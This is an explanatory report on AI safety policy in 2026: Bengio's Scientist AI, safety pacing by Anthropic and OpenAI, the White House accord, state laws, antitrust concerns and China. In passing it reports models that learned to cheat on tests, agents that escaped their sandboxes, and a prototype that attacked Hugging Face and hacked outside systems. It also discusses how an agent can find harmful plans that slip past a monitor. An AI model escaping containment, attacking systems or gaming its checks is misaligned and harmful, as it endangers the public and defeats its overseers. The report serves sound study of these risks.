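Yoshua Bengio wants to make general-purpose AI safer by building it without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a mathematical argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace unwanted goals to two parts of current training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate people and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Post-training rewards answers that people approve of, which encourages flattery and manipulation.

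The core of Scientist AI is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its designers would prepare the training data so that the Predictor distinguishes claims from facts. If a company states on its website that its product is safe, they would record in the data that the company said so on a certain date. The Predictor would have to estimate separately whether the product is safe, using the company's statement as one piece of evidence.

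Training would also reward the Predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone uses its answers. A model rewarded whenever its forecast of a bank run came true might learn to word its forecasts so that they caused one. The Predictor could also forecast a bank run, but training would not reward it for causing one.

Separate code proposes each action, such as installing a software patch, and uses the Predictor to estimate how likely it is to cause harm. The code blocks the action if taking it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with not taking it.

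Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most

C × R

If all possible Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

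LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that R should be tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards that coordination. The paper supports these expectations with arguments rather than measurements, and it proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

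LawZero is the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build the system. It had about 40 staff in July 2026, and in September LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. So far it has published mainly theory and experiments on existing open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation must achieve but haven't finished an algorithm for it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. According to Be Giant, these products will first be used to monitor other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and block harmful actions. A design intended to be safe from the start will therefore reach the market as a guardrail on models that have already been trained.

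The most serious objection is that customers want agents, while the safety argument covers only the Predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and any agent that a developer builds on top. An agent searches for plans that work, so even rare errors by the Predictor matter. If the Predictor wrongly clears one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that considers a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass the check. The agent could therefore cause damage even if the Predictor has no hidden goals.

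Bengio doesn't claim that the Predictor is enough by itself. He and Lu want to surround it with tight permissions, independent checks and monitoring that the agent can't detect or influence. These would reduce the danger from the Predictor's mistakes, but much of the system's safety would still depend on safeguards outside it.

### What a racing developer will pay for

A developer under competitive pressure will compare an early method with the fastest late alternative. Suppose an early method adds two weeks to every project, and without it one project in four develops a defect that takes 12 weeks to repair. Without the method, repairs then take an average of three weeks per project, so the early method saves time. But if the developer can mask the defect with a filter that takes one week to build, the average falls to a quarter of a week. The filter leaves the defect in the model, and users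 or the public bear most of the remaining risk. Good late guardrails can therefore make early design less attractive to a company in a hurry.

Competing developers may still adopt an early method if its safety tax is very low. For example, the training documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues tested reduced average ability only slightly, and a developer can use them without changing the model's architecture or training algorithm. Even a slight loss may be too much for a company trying to keep up with a rival, so the method will be easier to adopt if larger models lose less.

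Other early methods can spread because they improve the product, and proof tools are the best candidate. Dalrymple told ARIA that frontier developers are eager for difficult new training tasks, and that proofs provide good ones. A model can often pass software tests by cheating, but a proof has to hold for every case, so the checker is much harder to fool. Developers could use these tasks to make their models better programmers, and would reward less of the cheating that contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win", though it would improve only the kind of work that a checker can judge.

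Scientist AI would be much harder for a leading developer to adopt in full. LawZero says the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but customers pay for more than accurate predictions. Companies now produce their best agents by training the core model on the outcomes of its actions, and a developer would have to stop doing that. A guardrail based on the Predictor would be easier to sell, particularly since some large insurers, as Patriquin reports, have balked at covering losses caused by AI. Public money allows LawZero to attempt the full design without having to keep up with a rival's release date, but commercial developers will still want to know how capable the result is before they give up their current methods.

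## Slowing down alone and slowing down together

Most early safety work slows a developer down, and a developer that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. During 2026, the leading companies began to talk about pacing, which means advancing capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping altogether. Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed models on their own, and their leaders called for rules that would bind everyone.

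### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders believed that a careful company could make its competitors more careful too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and using something like market pressure to spread them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

A developer can spread a safety practice by publishing it, because rivals can copy a method with much less effort than it took to invent. The inventor loses little by sharing, since a disaster at a rival would probably hurt the inventor too. Recruits also spread practices when they tell the companies they turned down what persuaded them to go elsewhere, as Amodei asks Anthropic's recruits to do. A customer, such as a bank, that has read one supplier's detailed risk report may ask the next supplier for one. Published risk reports also help journalists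 and legislators judge the whole industry.

Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because the evaluator METR had developed much of the idea and the British government had asked companies for their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023.

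Protections against biological weapons are a weaker example. OpenAI switched on its strictest safeguards of this kind for a new agent in July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4. But OpenAI's framework already called for such safeguards at that level of capability, so the company might have added them then even if Anthropic hadn't.

If companies copy each other's caution because they compete for the same staff and customers, they can also copy each other's looser practices and the excuses for them. OpenAI added a clause about careless rivals to its framework in April 2025, and ten months later Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its lead over rivals.

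Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly so that its example carries weight, which leads others to copy its speed as well as its precautions. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's precautions are far from adequate. He also doubts that the hiring figures mean quite what they seem to. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so the companies that lose them may overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

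Amodei accepts that leading speeds up the field. He says that the strategy also works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does this, but not always.

It's hard to say how much Anthropic accelerates its rivals. OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 in about a week, so if Anthropic had never released that model, customers would have waited only about a week longer for one as good. By that measure the acceleration is tiny. Competing with Anthropic may also have led OpenAI to invest more and work faster for years. That effect could be larger, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic.

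### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the meantime, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They will look for security flaws, build tightly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, replace outside software with Anthropic's own, and clean up training data and reinforcement learning tasks.

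That last job is directly relevant to the summer's failures, since faulty tasks had taught models to cheat. Anthropic can also do it much more cheaply before a training run than after one. The delay is a rare case of a frontier developer postponing a model's most expensive stage to do safety work first.

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident prompted Anthropic's six-week training delay, and Amodei said that the company would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a little over half the usual gap between Anthropic's recent releases. But customers may not notice it, because a company can keep improving its existing model through post-training in the meantime. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller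 experiments, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, though far from all.

Anthropic could afford to wait. It had raised $81 billion in a public share sale on 19 November, the largest on record, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that still had to impress investors might have found it harder to delay training, though this doesn't make Anthropic's decision insincere.

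The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on improving later models' capabilities. Researchers can study the new model during those two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend it.

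OpenAI has also held models back. On 28 September, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because, as its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) explains in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence was also one of the traits OpenAI had trained into the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

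OpenAI has also paused training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI now describes a pause in September, also after an agent escaped, and says it came "at a real competitive cost". It's unclear whether these were separate pauses. In both accounts OpenAI stopped after an escape, whereas Anthropic says it delayed its model before anything had gone wrong.

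### What a delay of six weeks achieves

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The figure comes from the group's simulation of AI progress, in which AI speeds up research as it takes over more of the work. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay.

The number is small because research continues while the large training run is delayed. Suppose the delayed model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than the model it already uses. Over a 42-day delay, the company would then lose about two and a half days of research. This calculation is far simpler than the simulation, but it shows how delaying one model by weeks can delay progress by only days. When pretraining starts, researchers can also use any better methods they found in the meantime.

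Lifland expects much more from waiting periods. The table gives the project's median estimates, which it calls highly uncertain. The estimates assume that companies apply the wait the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
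| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delay to a training run happens once, while a waiting period applies to every new model. Each wait also delays the next model, which probably explains why the later milestone moves further than the earlier one.

The estimates for the longer wait are generous because they assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If a regulator counted a 10% improvement as significant, a company could make two 6% improvements and never have to wait. To prevent this, the rule would have to measure progress from the last model that completed a waiting period, rather than from the last model the company trained.

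The 2 to 3 days measure only the effect on speed, which wasn't Anthropic's main purpose. If the company finishes its security work by January, thieves will be less likely to steal the new model, even if it arrives almost as early as it would have otherwise. Only tests of the finished model can begin to show whether the extra six weeks improve its alignment.

### From a staff statement to four chief executives

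One company's delay achieves little if its rivals carry on, as the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh also suggest. Employees of the frontier companies had made this point in July in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They also wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

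The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. By mid-September, 1,386 people had signed, up from 1,134 in July. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei.

The signatories had different hopes for the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted it to create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and hoped they would start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Such common knowledge could matter a great deal if each company privately wants to slow down but suspects that the others don't. Ilya Sutskever, who once co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort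 had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

In the first of his two essays on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

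His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

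The other leading companies responded within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of xAI, who hadn't joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

These endorsements committed the companies to little, since nobody had yet said how much they would have to slow down. They still mattered because each chief executive had now told the others in public that he would accept a slower pace, and in *Racing to Ruin*, firms that trust each other a little more are much less likely to race to the end. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a critic of the plan, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to act without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their words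 would look like a bid for "regulatory capture". Both companies have since delayed models, which meets at least part of his challenge.

### Why competitors can't simply agree

Six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

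American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If four bakeries agree to bake less bread, customers pay more, and the law treats the agreement as a cartel. The law generally allows a bakery to bake less on its own, even if it does so because it expects the others to do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes firms keeping pace with each other only by watching and responding, which may be lawful. Negotiating and signing a common limit is much riskier legally.

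Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978, a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had stopped its members from competing on price because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend such a rule by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies could argue that their case is different because an AI catastrophe would harm people who had bought nothing from them, but a court might not agree.

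A public statement that the industry should slow down isn't proof that companies have agreed to do so, and American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law. The lawsuit could still make companies more reluctant to discuss specific dates and limits. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share safety methods and incident reports, but it would probably help less with an agreement to delay products, which is closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

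A law that slows every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves.

### The White House accord

The US government hadn't wanted such a law. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the administration believed a hands-off policy would best ensure that the US won, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. After the summer's incidents, the administration chose a voluntary agreement.

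On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models don't break into other systems.
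2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The later layers could have helped in the Hugging Face case, where early warnings inside OpenAI didn't reach the people who needed them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the auditors would make such warnings harder to ignore, if its members understood them and were willing to overrule the executives.

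None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. This matters because in Gan's model companies offset part of the benefit of audits by moving faster. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, although the text says governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Amodei's own proposal goes further than the third layer, which promises independent assessment. An auditor who visits once a year and has far less access than an employee could satisfy that promise.

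The accord includes a promise to meet regularly and set common standards. This could become the most useful part for pacing, because companies that trust each other's tests are better able to respond to each other's restraint. But the meetings also bring competitors together, which raises the antitrust question again.

### State laws and proposed speed limits

Three American states have passed binding rules for large frontier developers. The Paypers, a trade news site, summarised the laws of California and New York in November, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in July.

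| State law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |

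None of these laws limits the speed of development. They may slow a company slightly, since audits and frameworks take work. A company that publishes its rules may also find them harder to break quietly. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in November, so the laws will have to work mainly through publicity, lawsuits and the fear of stricter rules.

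Deadlines for reporting incidents also help only once a company knows an incident has happened. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after it made the connection, so a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, while better monitoring would have.

Amodei wants a federal law that would go much further. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. It would also block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule.

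Lifland supports most of this but doubts that thresholds are the best way to control speed. A regulator applying one has to decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and the science of risk assessment isn't yet good enough to settle that. Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. A cap might let a company with 100,000 chips use 10,000 for research and the rest to serve customers. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure danger. But a cap slows harmless research as much as dangerous research, and someone still has to decide whether an experiment that improves both safety and capability counts towards it.

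OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that the two companies' proposals are very similar on this point.

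OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each 50% has a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to influence by training for a particular exam, as long as the test text stays secret.

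But much of AI's recent progress has come from post-training, which can make a model far better at carrying out a cyberattack without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss the improvements that worried companies in 2026. OpenAI partly allows for this by saying the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

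### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has some basis in economics. A company with billions of dollars can pay for audits, vetting and embedded evaluators far more easily than a new competitor. A rule that stopped anyone from going past the current frontier could also preserve the position of the companies already there. As Berkowitz observes, agreeing to a slowdown may be the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules that it didn't choose.

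Lawmakers can reduce the first problem by exempting small companies. New York's law applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The second problem is less clear, because the leaders can lose their advantage by slowing down. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused development for three months while everyone else continued, the best open-weight model would roughly catch up with them. The leaders would benefit from a rule that also slowed their followers, but a rule that applied only to the leaders would help their competitors.

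Some protection for incumbents might even make AI safer, since a race with fewer firms is less dangerous in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But fewer firms could also mean higher prices, and a company's selfish reasons for supporting a rule don't show whether the effect on safety or the effect on prices matters more.

### China and the length of the lead

Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down together only as far as their lead over China allows. Beyond that point, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. He therefore combines pacing with export controls on advanced chips, which would also slow Chinese developers. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

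By the AI Futures Project's figures, the waiting period that Amodei proposes might delay the later milestone in the table by 3.5 to 5 months, which is longer than the three-month American lead. This comparison is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because it assumes that Chinese developers would keep their present pace.

China hasn't matched the American companies' change of tone. Berkowitz wrote in September that no one there was having a similar moment of doubt, and no Chinese company signed the accord. Beijing may still be open to international rules. In July 2025, it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but presented it mainly as a way to share the technology and coordinate its governance, not to slow it down.

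The two governments did take one step in September, when President Xi Jinping visited the United States and the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these moves. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It wouldn't limit what either side builds, but officials who have used it to handle a small incident may find it easier to discuss larger steps.

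### Checking that companies keep their promises

Pacing depends on promises that outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic, for example, says it won't use a new model for capabilities research for 14 days, but it may use the model for other work in that time. An engineer might ask the model to fix a bug in software that both the safety team and the pretraining team use. Whether this breaks the promise depends on how Anthropic defines capabilities research, and only someone with access to the company's internal records could find out that it happened.

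Amodei's embedded evaluators would have such access. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Rivals could then slow down with less fear that another company was secretly racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that fear makes restraint fail when progress stays hidden for too long.

After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its own supervisors had noticed some of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them, even though they had legal powers. An evaluator who works inside an AI company at its invitation has no such powers. The evaluator can report a problem, but the company can ignore the report or end the arrangement. Embedded evaluators will be much more effective if the law requires companies to admit them and gives someone the power to act on what they find.

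Governments would find it harder still to check each other. Inspectors can look for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and specialised equipment, but they can't as easily tell what the chips inside are doing. Neither the United States nor China would readily let the other's inspectors see its most advanced systems.

### Whether only an international halt is enough

Some critics think all these measures are too small. Lifland believes that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very low, and no American lead is nearly that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and look for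 ways to slow China down.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extreme danger, proposed a treaty led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs and require monitoring of large collections of AI chips. US Senator Bernie Sanders wants a law that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

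Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Besides his worry about authoritarian states, he thinks a halt would delay large benefits, such as cures for diseases. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Their disagreement is mostly about how long alignment will take and how much risk is acceptable in the meantime. If another year or two of careful work would make powerful AI safe, a waiting period and a few delayed models could provide part of that time, and the American lead might cover much of the rest. If it will take ten years, a three-month lead makes little difference, and only an agreement that includes China could provide enough time. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, which is a good reason to start negotiating early but not evidence that the smaller steps will be enough.

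The smaller steps may still make an agreement more likely. A government that asks a rival to accept limits on AI will be more convincing if its own companies are already subject to them, and inspectors who have learned to verify a waiting period in San Francisco will be better prepared to verify one elsewhere. But companies and governments may treat a delay of a few weeks as a substitute for the harder negotiations.
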